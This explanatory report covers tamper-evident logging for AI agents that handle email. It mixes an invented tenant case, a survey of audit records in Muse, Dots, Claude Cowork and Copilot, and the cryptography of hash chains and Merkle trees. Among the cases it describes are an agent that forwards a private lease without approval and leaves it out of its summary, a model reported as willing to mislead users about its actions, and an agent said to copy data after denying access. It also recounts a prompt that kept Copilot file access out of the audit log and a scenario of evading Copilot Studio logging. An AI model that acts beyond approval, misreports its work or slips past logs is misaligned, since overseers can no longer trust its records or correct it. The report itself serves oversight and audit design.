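# Tamper-evident logs and summaries of AI-handled communications: what users can verify about what an agent did

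## What records exist when an agent sends a message for someone?

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes to its entries, but does not prevent them. Standards bodies and safety researchers now want such logs for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as sending email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks organizations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident, and asks developers to build screens where end users can inspect what an agent did for them.

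Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a consumer agent that sends email on its user's behalf and shows a "complete audit trail" of its work. A user who wasn't watching learns what happened mostly from the agent's summary, meaning any short account of the work that the user sees, or from a log that the company behind the agent keeps. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that how far anyone can trust such a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Even a short email exchange leaves at least six records, not all written by the same party.

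### The parties

An agent consists of a language model, which by itself can only turn text into more text, and a harness around it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the system that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps information and when the work may stop. To send an email, the model writes a request with the text and the address. The harness carries out the request through the mail service and returns the result to the model as text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the harness should also instrument every step for logging, so the program that performs an action normally also writes the record of it.

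The provider is the company that runs the agent and keeps its log. Some providers use their own model, while others rent one from another company, which then sees every exchange between the harness and the model.

After the message leaves the harness, the mail service accepts it and passes it on to the recipient. Crocker (2009) wrote in *Internet Mail Architecture* that users of email "can be people, organizations, or processes", and he described mail programs that send on behalf of someone who is absent. None of the core identifiers he lists for a message shows whether a person or a program composed it, so an agent's email looks to the recipient like an email from the user.

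### Ana's task

An invented case will serve from here on. Ana rents a flat. Some weeks ago she connected her mailbox to an agent and gave it permission to read and send mail. On Monday her landlord writes to ask whether she will renew her lease, and mentions that a letting agency is handling the paperwork. Ana tells the agent to answer him. It then does the following:

1. It reads the thread.
2. It drafts a reply that accepts the renewal.
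3. It shows Ana the draft and asks for her approval, which she gives by pressing a button.
4. It sends the reply to the landlord.
5. It forwards her current lease to the letting agency, without asking her.
6. It archives the thread.

The agent closes with a summary: "I've replied to your landlord and archived the conversation." Both statements are true, but the summary doesn't mention that the agent also sent a private document to a stranger.

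This could happen without malice or an unusual failure. An agent might treat the forwarding as a natural part of dealing with a renewal, and products do let agents take some steps alone. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse asks before it sends an email but completes "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* describes a real case worse than Ana's, in which the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox.

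### What the task leaves behind

| Record | What it holds about Ana's task | Who writes it | Who could change or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The reply and the archiving | The model | The provider |
| Activity log | A list of actions, which may or may not include the forwarding | The harness | The provider |
| Full record | Every message, tool call and result, including Ana's press of the button | The harness | The provider |
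| Sent folder | Normally both emails, with the lease attached to one | The mail service, on instructions from the sending software | Ana, the agent while it has access, the mail service |
| Mail server log | Addresses, times and delivery status of both emails | The mail service | The mail service |
| Recipients' copies | The reply, in the landlord's mailbox; the lease, in the agency's | Each recipient's mail service | Each recipient and its mail service |

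The summary, the activity log and the full record differ greatly in detail, but all come from inside the provider's system. *The Singapore Consensus* calls for a log that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and the influence of what it read. Such a record would contain the forwarding and perhaps the reason for it, such as the landlord's remark about the agency. But the extra detail would still come from the same source. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness was the only writer of the record. The paper calls such a record hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove it. Its experiments used coding tasks, but this point applies equally to correspondence because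 it depends only on who keeps the log. If Ana's summary, activity log and full record all agree, she still has no independent confirmation of what the agent did.

If the provider rents its model, the model company's stored copy of each call may be a partial exception. In one set of test runs, Dai and colleagues found that the company's copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a ledger they had kept outside the harness. In Ana's case, such a copy could show that the model asked the harness to forward the lease, but not that the email was sent.

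Ana's Sent folder is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the mail service keeps it. Crocker notes that email does not require a Sent folder. When software sends mail through Microsoft's interface, Microsoft saves a copy in the folder by default, but the software can turn this off with a single setting. In Gmail, nobody can attach the SENT label by hand, but Google also applies it to messages that software inserts straight into the mailbox with the user's address in the From line. According to Google's *Method* page for that command, inserting a message does not send it. An agent with enough access to Ana's mailbox could therefore accidentally leave a sent email out of the folder or add one that was never sent.

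The mail server log is harder for an agent to tamper with, because the mail service writes it while moving the message. According to Google's *Find messages with Email Log Search*, each message typically has five to seven log entries per recipient, each giving the status at one step of delivery. Google does not let administrators read message contents there. It also limits searches for messages older than 30 days. Microsoft's equivalent tool reaches back 90 days, according to *New Message trace in Exchange admin center in Exchange Online*. Both tools are for administrators of an organization's accounts. Ana has a personal mailbox and no administrator, so she would have to ask the mail company itself.

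Neither Ana nor her provider can access the letting agency's copy, just as neither can access the server log. Ana's mail service can't access it either, as long as the agency uses a different one. The copy contains the lease, the address it came from and the trace lines that each relay added to the header. In Crocker's description, nobody alters these lines afterwards. The landlord's copy is no substitute, because a forwarded email counts as a new message with its own recipients, and the landlord's copy doesn't show that the email was forwarded. The agent also read and archived the thread, which put nothing in anyone else's mailbox. For those actions, Ana has only the provider's records and whatever her own mail service keeps.

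An outside record is a record of an agent's action kept by a party that the agent's provider does not control. Whether a record qualifies depends on the companies involved. If the company that provides Ana's agent also runs her mailbox, the only outside records are the recipients' copies, because the company controls her Sent folder and the server log.

### Four questions to ask of a log

On Friday the letting agency thanks Ana for sending her lease, and she opens the provider's activity log. She may want to know whether someone has altered the log, whether it was true when the harness wrote it, whether anything is missing, and whether she approved what it describes. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

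A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. If Monday's log listed the forwarding and Friday's does not, the log has been altered and has lost its integrity. Tamper-evident logs address this problem.

Dai and colleagues use the word "seal" for a protection that the harness computes over its own record. A seal shows that the record has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that it was accurate to begin with. A harness can also make a false entry by mistake. For example, it might log "reply delivered" as soon as Microsoft's mail interface returns the code "202 Accepted". Microsoft warns that this code means only that it has accepted the request, and that processing may not have finished. If delivery then fails, the unaltered entry is false.

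Ana's summary has a different fault. Nobody altered it and every statement in it is true, but it leaves out a relevant action. Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record), and Zhao points to an international auditing standard that does so. The two need different checks. Ana can check an entry that says "replied to landlord" by asking the landlord, but a missing entry leaves her with nothing to ask about. She learned of the forwarding only because the agency happened to write to her. To look for gaps systematically, she needs a second list of sent messages from a source other than the harness.

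Users probably care most about whether they approved a message, and even a perfect log may not settle that. The full record of Ana's task could be unaltered, true and complete, and still include an email that she never approved. She did press the button for the reply, but the evidence of her approval is weaker than it seems. The harness wrote the entry for that press. In a worked example about a firm's email agent, Zhao treats such an entry as proof only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. It does not establish what the person understood, or that the text on the screen was the text that went out. Gmail deletes a draft on sending it and creates a new message in its place, according to Google's *Gmail API overview*, so the draft itself may be gone. A press may also be habitual. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's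 executives worried about people approving requests reflexively when an agent asks about every small action.

Zhao contrasts the logged confirmation with a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues and records. A grant can be specific. In Zhao's example, the firm's policy requires a grant that names an email's recipient and identifies its attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. Ana's grant, which she gave when she connected her mailbox, covers sending mail in general, so her mail service had no reason to refuse the forwarded lease. The agent had permission to send it but not her approval, so a provider that answers her complaint with "you authorized the agent to send email" would be right only about the permission.

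### Hashes and signatures

Checks on these records rely on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which takes a file or message of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file. According to another definition in the glossary, changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. It is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs that share a hash.

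Suppose Ana hashes her lease and the letting agency hashes the file it received. If the hashes match, the agency has exactly her file, and neither side had to show the other the document. A mismatch is less informative, because saving the lease again as a new PDF will usually change the hash but not the wording. Crocker notes that mail relays may also change a message's encoding in transit. The parties therefore have to agree on precisely what they are hashing.

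The same comparison works on a log, as long as Ana has the older hash. If she noted the hash of Monday's entries on Monday night, and the same entries give a different hash on Friday, someone has changed them. If the provider keeps both the log and the only copy of the hash, it can edit the log, compute a new hash and show her a pair that matches. Chaining the entries together by their hashes does not reveal the edit unless someone else holds an earlier hash.

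A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer signs the data with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a valid signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has changed it since, and it keeps the signer from credibly denying the signature later. It does not hide the contents. The protection against denial is the most useful to Ana. If she downloads a signed copy of the activity log on Monday, the provider cannot easily disown that version on Friday. But the provider chooses what to sign, and its signature would be just as valid on a log that left out the lease.

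## What can users of current assistants see?

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all keep records of what their assistants do, but how much a user can read depends mostly on the kind of account. Users with personal accounts see only what the app displays. Companies on larger business plans can retrieve lists of events or whole transcripts, but these normally go to an administrator, even when the mail belongs to an employee.

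### Muse and Dots

When Muse opened to adults in the UK in November 2026, Meta described the agent's log in slightly more detail than it had at launch. Meta says Muse keeps "a full record" of its past actions and plans, and that the record also lists the permissions the user has approved. This sounds more like an activity log than a full record. Meta doesn't say whether users can open the tool calls and their results, or see the exact text of a sent email. Users can also watch Muse browse the web and take over at any point.

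The list of permissions could matter a good deal to Ana. Muse needs approval for every purchase, but for other tasks the user can let it act without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. Suppose Ana had given Muse a standing permission to send email. The log would then contain the permission and, if it is complete, the forwarded lease, but no approval of that particular message. Meta says each yes covers only what the user approved, but the entry may not be precise enough to show whether "send email" included sending a private document to a new address.

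Muse's outgoing actions also pass through a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately on the same virtual machine. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. A list of actions kept by the Sentinel could show an email missing from Muse's own log. Neither of Meta's posts mentions such a list, and Meta would control it if it exists.

The posts also don't mention a retention period, a way to export the log, or any signature, hash or outside check. They describe a reset that deletes all of a user's Muse data, so someone who finds a strange email and resets the agent in alarm may well destroy the record of how it was sent. Ana would be wise to take screenshots before a reset, although they are a poor substitute for an export.

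Meta has also promised, for later in 2026, a version of Muse's virtual machine encrypted with a key that only the user holds. If the log sits inside that machine, Meta could no longer open it and edit entries, but Meta's software would still write them.

Users can also ask Muse what it is doing and what it can access, but the answer is another summary. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* describes a journalist who found Muse copying his message database after it had denied having access to his chat history. Meta disputes this account, according to IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern*.

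OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on September 29, 2026, at first only on its more expensive plans. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports their extension to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes OpenAI as saying that users can open this computer at any time to check what the dot is doing, and that the dot can message them with progress, questions and decisions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

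A live view helps only while the user is watching, so if a dot sends an email overnight, its user will probably learn of it the next morning from the dot's own message. Users have a particular reason to be careful with such messages. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that, one day before the launch, OpenAI shelved a more powerful version of its Astra model because it showed a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. Dots launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so the finding doesn't apply directly to them.

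OpenAI has put more emphasis on controls that apply before an agent acts. Dots start with built-in rules about when to ask for approval, and users can add their own. Changing a password or permanently deleting data requires explicit consent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. These controls don't give the user a history to read afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help section lists a setup guide for Dots and a set of questions about privacy and safety, but no article devoted to an activity log.

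Users of Dots cannot currently view or edit the individual memories a dot builds from connected apps, according to Search Engine Journal's review of the help pages at the end of September. A dot may also look through connected sources before anyone asks it to, and may save private notes. While doing so, it cannot send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. In Ana's case, a dot could read the landlord's email overnight and remember parts of it that she has no way to look up. Muse users can see and edit what it remembers. Resetting either assistant deletes its conversations and memories.

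OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that individual ChatGPT users can export their data. An exported conversation would preserve what the dot told Ana, which is not a list of its tool calls. For business customers, OpenAI introduced a Compliance API, which lets a company's software fetch time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files and memories. The announcement predates Dots, so it doesn't show whether those records include a dot's work.

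### Claude Cowork

Anthropic documents the records of Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in far more detail. Customers on personal plans get none of the three kinds of records.

The audit log is the oldest, and Anthropic offers it to organizations on its Enterprise plan. Their owners can export the past 180 days through a download link that works for 24 hours. The log lists events such as sign-ins, invitations, file uploads, and the creation, renaming and deletion of conversations. It omits chat titles and contents, though an organization's primary owner can get chat inputs and outputs through a separate data export. The published list of events has no entry for tool calls or Cowork. If Ana used Cowork at a company, the company's audit log might show that she signed in on Monday, but not that her agent sent anything.

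Each row of this log has nine columns, including the time of writing, the person, the event, the internet address and the device. None of them holds a hash, a signature or a running number. A running number would be the simplest protection against deletion, because a missing row would leave a gap in the sequence.

Anthropic's Compliance API had the same gap for a while. A company could use it to retrieve an employee's ordinary chats with Claude, but not the Cowork sessions in which Claude worked on files and used other software. By August 2026 Anthropic had extended the API to Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, as a beta for Enterprise customers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the extension "closes a gap".

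The interface now returns one transcript per session, stored on Anthropic's servers. It contains the prompts, responses and tool call contents, with a verified user ID, an email address and timestamps. This is close to a full record. For Ana's task, it should contain the request to forward the lease, including the agency's address. The beta excludes sessions that run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the announcement doesn't state how long Anthropic keeps the transcripts.

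Companies can pass this data to outside software. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of products that accept it. Mimecast, for example, brings Claude conversations into the system a company already uses to oversee its email, and Hadrius stores them in an archive built for the recordkeeping duties of financial advisers. Such a copy is useful as evidence because the company could compare it with Anthropic's version of a conversation and see if the two later differed. The copy would still lack anything that was missing from Anthropic's version when the software fetched it.

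The third record is a live stream of events, which Anthropic offers on its Team and Enterprise plans. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring data. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream records every tool call and whether it succeeded. It also records whether the user approved the action, rejected it, or had already given a permission that let it start automatically. A shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt.

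This would partly answer Ana's question about approval. Her reply to the landlord would appear as approved by the user, and the forwarded lease as automatic. Her employer would store both entries on its own system moments after the harness wrote them and could keep them for as long as it liked. Anthropic could not revise them afterwards.

Much of this is missing by default. No events flow until an administrator enters an address to receive them. Even then, current versions of the desktop app leave out the text of prompts and responses and the inputs to tools unless the administrator turns them on. This default also omits the names of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to services such as mailboxes. The stream might therefore show that a connected tool ran automatically at 10:14, but not that it sent an email. Administrators can't turn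 the content on for Cowork sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app, or for scheduled cloud tasks, which users are least likely to be watching.

### Copilot's missing file names

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organization's own files and mail. When it uses a file, Microsoft's audit log should include an entry naming that file. Administrators can search this log. They can also use compliance records stored in the user's mailbox and a programming interface for the interaction history, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*. The organization's license and settings determine how long the audit entries are kept.

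On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, discovered that Copilot's audit log was incomplete. He was trying to trigger log entries for a feature his company was building. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he explains that the fault was easy to reproduce. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log recorded the access, but if he also asked it not to link to the file, he got the summary and the log had no record of the access.

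Korman describes the log as empty in these cases, while Office 365 IT Pros more exactly describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. Either way, an investigator searching for everyone who had opened a particular document would not have found someone who read it through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have exploited this on purpose. Korman thought it also happened by accident, because he had noticed the fault before he knew how to cause it. He could no longer show an accidental case because Copilot had truncated his chat history, so the user's own view could not supply what the administrator's log lacked.

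Korman reported the fault to the Microsoft Security Response Center. On July 7 the center marked it as "reproducing", the stage before work on a fix begins. By July 10 Copilot's behavior had already changed. On August 2 Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on August 17 and that he could publish a day later.

Korman then asked for a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Microsoft refused, at first because customers would receive the fix automatically. According to the heise online article *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue these numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. When Korman raised this policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that this fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On August 14, Microsoft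 told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

That last decision is harder to defend than the missing number. A company can allow for a gap in its log if it knows the dates. Without a notice, it would keep treating the absence of an entry as evidence that nobody had opened the file. The gap may also have been long, since Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had demonstrated the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024.

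The reported method no longer works. Office 365 IT Pros tried a similar prompt on August 22, 2025, telling Copilot not to link to the file or cite it, and the audit record still listed the files Copilot had used. This was only one prompt in one organization's account, but it directly tested the reported problem. The fix doesn't add missing file names to older entries, and none of these reports mentions any attempt by Microsoft to restore them.

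The fault concerned reading files, but it applies fairly directly to correspondence. When an agent reads a mail thread, nothing appears in anyone else's mailbox, so a similar gap in Ana's log would be very hard to discover from outside.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Organizations use another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, to build their own agents, and the gap there concerned changes to those agents. In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs noticed that some settings changes produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). Its researchers created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes the log held only two kinds of entry from Copilot Studio, and nothing more had arrived after 24 hours, the normal allowance for slow entries.

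Four kinds of event were missing: changes to an agent's sign-in requirement, changes to the service that logs its conversations, sharing the agent with other users, and publishing a new version. Datadog describes a scenario in which someone with editing rights exploits these gaps by removing the sign-in requirement, switching off the conversation log and publishing the result, then returning as an anonymous visitor to extract the agent's data. Microsoft's usual record of Copilot interactions would not have captured that visit, because it requires a signed-in user. Datadog doesn't report that anyone carried out this attack.

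Datadog reported the gap on September 2, 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, again rated it "important", and had fixed the logging of all four events by October 5. Datadog confirmed the fixes in a retest. Microsoft judged that a fifth event on Datadog's list was being logged as intended and updated the documentation to reflect this.

On November 13 Datadog repeated the test and found that two of the four events, changes to the sign-in requirement and to conversation logging, were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix for mid-January 2026, and on January 16 one of the two events was appearing some of the time. On March 2 Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but when Datadog published its findings on March 10, neither event was being logged consistently. The available evidence suggests that the gap is only partly closed. An administrator would most want to see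 these two events because they show when someone has let people use an agent without signing in or has turned off its conversation log.

Korman and Datadog found these faults by performing an action, waiting, and looking for its log entry. Ana could test her own agent by having it send a few emails to a second address of hers, with and without attachments, and comparing the activity log with what arrives. If they matched, she would know only that the log recorded those actions correctly on that day. The same limit applies to Datadog's October retest, which also passed.

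### The products compared

| Record | Contents | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Export | Signature, hash or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse log | Actions, plans, approved permissions | The user | No period stated; a reset deletes Muse data | None described | None described |
| Dots | Live view of the dot's computer; messages from the dot | The user | Until a reset, for conversations and memories | ChatGPT data export; coverage of a dot's actions unclear | None reported |
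| Cowork: audit log | Account and conversation events, no tool calls | Enterprise owners | Export reaches back 180 days | Yes | None described |
| Cowork: Compliance API (beta) | Prompts, responses, tool calls | Enterprise compliance and security teams | No period stated | Yes | None described; outside archives can hold copies |
| Cowork: event stream | Tool calls and approvals; content off by default | Team and Enterprise administrators | As long as the customer chooses | Sent live to the customer's system | None described; the customer holds its own copy |
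| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | Interactions and the files used | Administrators | Depends on license and settings | Yes | None reported |

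## How does a tamper-evident log work?

None of these companies describes a hash or signature over its log, although the techniques are decades old and cost little to run. Suppose Ana's provider did add them. Its log already holds two entries from Sunday, and Monday's task adds six more:

1. Filed a receipt (Sunday)
2. Declined an invitation (Sunday)
3. Read the landlord's thread
4. Drafted a reply
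5. Recorded Ana's approval
6. Sent the reply
7. Forwarded the lease to the letting agency
8. Archived the thread

Here the harness logged the forwarding correctly. Someone at the provider may later wish that it hadn't.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry gets a hash that also covers the hash before it. If eᵢ is an entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

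hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The starting value h₀ is fixed, for example a row of zeros. The harness computes h₁ from h₀ and the entry about the receipt, h₂ from h₁ and the entry about the invitation, and so on up to h₈. The last hash therefore depends on all eight entries and their order.

Suppose somebody changes entry 7 from "forwarded lease" to "checked calendar" on Wednesday. A checker who recomputes the chain matches the stored hashes through h₆ but gets a different h₇, which locates the edit at entry 7. The person who made the edit can hide this mismatch by replacing the stored h₇ and h₈ with recomputed values. The chain is then consistent, but the final hash, h₈, has changed. If Ana saved the original 32-byte h₈ on Monday night, she can detect the edit by comparing it with the new one. Deleting, inserting or swapping entries would also change the final hash.

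*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, which decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and logs each decision. Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A built-in check recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether it was caused by a gap in the numbers, a wrong link to the previous row, or altered contents. Another function returns the latest hash so the operator can store it elsewhere.

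Checking a long chain is slow. To confirm that entry 1 lies behind h₈, Ana also needs entries 2 to 8, because each of them goes into the calculation. The work grows in proportion to the length of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log that avoids this problem. In a chain of 80 million events, proving that the log contains a randomly chosen event would require sending an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB.

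### Merkle trees

Their design uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Each entry first gets a hash of its own, called a leaf. The log keeper then hashes each pair of neighboring leaves together, then each pair of results, until only one hash remains. This last hash is the root. In Ana's log, the leaves are L1 to L8, the root is R8, and N5-6 is the hash that covers entries 5 and 6:

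```
                       R8
                /              \
          N1-4                    N5-8
         /    \                  /    \
      N1-2    N3-4            N5-6    N7-8
      /  \    /  \            /  \    /  \
     L1  L2  L3  L4          L5  L6  L7  L8
```

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes its tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's. The system puts a zero byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a one byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could join L7 and L8 and pass the result off as a single log entry, because its hash would be N7-8.

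The log keeper signs the root together with the number of entries and, in Certificate Transparency, the time. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) uses "checkpoint" for the short summary of a log that a user stores, and a signed root with the number of entries is a checkpoint in this sense. Ana needs to save only the checkpoint, not the log itself.

Suppose she has a checkpoint for the eight-entry log, and the provider shows her entry 7. To prove that the entry belongs to the log, the provider also sends three hashes: L8, N5-6 and N1-4. Ana's software then does the following:

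1. It hashes entry 7 to get L7.
2. It hashes L7 and L8 together to get N7-8.
3. It hashes N5-6 and N7-8 together to get N5-8.
4. It hashes N1-4 and N5-8 together to get the root.

If the result matches the root in her checkpoint, entry 7 was in the log at that position with exactly this wording. Any other wording would give a different L7, and therefore a different root. This check is called an inclusion proof, and Ana can do it without seeing any of the other seven entries.

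Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, and since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, the proof is 640 bytes.

Ana may also want to check that the log has only grown since she last looked. Suppose her phone saved an earlier checkpoint just after the reply went out, when the log had six entries. The tree then had N1-4 on its left and N5-6 on its right, so its root was R6 = H(N1-4 || N5-6), leaving out the prefix. To connect the two checkpoints, the provider sends a consistency proof made up of N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. Her phone hashes N1-4 and N5-6 together and compares the result with R6. It then hashes N5-6 and N7-8 together to get N5-8, hashes N1-4 and N5-8 together, and compares the result with R8. If both results match, the first six entries are the same in both versions, because both roots were computed from the same two hashes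 covering those entries. For a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof never needs more than 21 hashes.

A consistency proof doesn't show what happened between checkpoints. The provider could have written entry 7 and deleted it a minute later, before issuing the second checkpoint. The log would then have had seven entries and passed the same test. A checkpoint protects only the entries it covers, and only once somebody outside the provider has a copy.

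Somebody also has to run the checks. According to Crosby and Wallach, a log keeper that knows nobody will check a checkpoint can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Checking a random selection of checkpoints is enough to catch a log keeper that tampers regularly. Ana is unlikely to do this by hand, but an app could do it in the background, preferably one her provider didn't write. The load on the log keeper is small. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than one person's agent would produce.

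Searching is harder because the proof needed to look up a particular item in a tree ordered by time grows in proportion to the size of the log, as Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs. Ana didn't know about the action that started her trouble, so she couldn't have asked for proof of entry 7. She would do better to ask for every entry in which the agent sent something out, with proof that the list is complete.

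Crosby and Wallach found a way to do this with flags. Whoever submits an entry can flag it, and each hash higher in the tree carries the flag if either of the two directly below it does. The flags are included in the data that is hashed. In Ana's log, entries 6 and 7 would have an "outgoing" flag. N5-6, N7-8, N5-8 and the root would inherit it, but N1-4 would not. The provider could then answer her request with entries 6 and 7 and the unflagged hashes L5, L8 and N1-4. Her software could confirm that the unflagged hashes cover no flagged entries. However, the method relies on entries being flagged correctly, and in an agent's log the harness would set the flags. If it logged the forwarding without a flag, the list would omit that entry and the proof would still succeed.

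### Forward security

A log also needs protection against intruders who break into the machine that writes it. Otherwise, an intruder who steals the current key could use it to rewrite old entries.

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a scheme in which the key keeps changing. It relies on message authentication codes, which are short tags computed from a piece of data and a secret key. HMAC, which builds the tag from a hash function, is a common kind. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each new entry, the logging machine does four things:

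1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for the latest hash in the chain.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the old key.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has finished entry 7. The intruder finds the key for entry 8 but can't work out any earlier key, because nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards. The intruder can write anything as entry 8, but can't produce a valid tag for a changed entry 7. This property is called forward security, and Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Bellare and Yee with first defining it for logs. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every tag.

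Ma and Tsudik also found two weaknesses in the scheme. One is that an intruder can delete entries from the end of the log. If entries 6 to 8 are deleted, the remaining five still have valid tags, and the trusted machine won't detect the deletion unless it has the expected entry count. This attack is realistic because the newest entries are the most likely to show a break-in.

An intruder can also alter old entries that the trusted machine hasn't received yet, rebuild the chain and put a valid tag on the newest entry. A reviewer who has the trusted machine check only that tag will find nothing wrong. The trusted machine detects the change later, when it receives the whole log and checks each of the older tags.

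Ma and Tsudik address this by combining every new tag into a single running tag and erasing the separate ones. To cut off the last three entries, an intruder would need the running tag from just after entry 5, which no longer exists.

Forward security does little to protect Ana from the provider. If the provider runs both machines, it has the first key and can derive all the later ones. Schneier and Kelsey were protecting a machine that is honest until someone takes it over. Kelsey later repeated, in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the log keeper may be dishonest from the start, so their design needs outsiders to hold checkpoints.

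### Codes and signatures

Whether Ana can check the log herself depends on whether the provider uses authentication codes or signatures. With an authentication code such as HMAC, the same key creates and checks each tag. If the provider keeps the key to itself, Ana has to take its word that a tag is valid. If it gives her the key, she can check the tags but could also forge them, so they would prove nothing to a court.

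With signatures, Ana can check the log using only the provider's public key. She can't forge the log with that key, which also protects the provider. Hicks lists a similar guarantee for Certificate Transparency, called "non-frameability", which means that nobody can make an honest log keeper appear to have misbehaved.

Yavuz, Ning and Reiter explain that logging schemes with shared keys don't allow public checking, while schemes with signatures require more computation from both the logger and the checker. The extra computation hardly matters for an email agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) reports that a signature takes one or two milliseconds per record, and an agent takes far longer to write an email. So there is little technical reason to give Ana a log that she can't check herself.

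### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's document proposes a common log format for AI agents, built on a hash chain. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an IETF standard. In the draft, Sharif aims for the standards track, but the IETF's record for the first version, from March 2026, lists no publication stream or intended status. The second version came out on August 19, 2026, and expires on February 19, 2027.

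Other drafts differ on who should write and sign the log. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own record. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want the user's software, the agent and the outside service each to record its own part.

Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. His worked example is a payment of £500, but the entry for Ana's forwarded lease might look like this:

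| Field | What it holds | Entry for the forwarded lease |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | A random identifier for the record | A new identifier |
| timestamp | The time of the event | Monday, 10:14:07 UTC |
| agent_id | An identifier for the agent | Ana's agent |
| agent_version | The version of the agent's software | 2.1.0 |
| session_id | An identifier shared by all records of one session | Monday's session |
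| action_type | One of seven types, such as a tool call, a decision or an error | tool_call |
| action_detail | Details that depend on the type | The tool's name and a hash of its parameters |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | success |
| trust_level | How well the agent's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 | L0 |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous record | The record of the sent reply |
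| prev_hash | The SHA-256 hash of the previous record | The hash of that record |
| record_phase | Whether the harness wrote the record before, during or after the action | post_execution |

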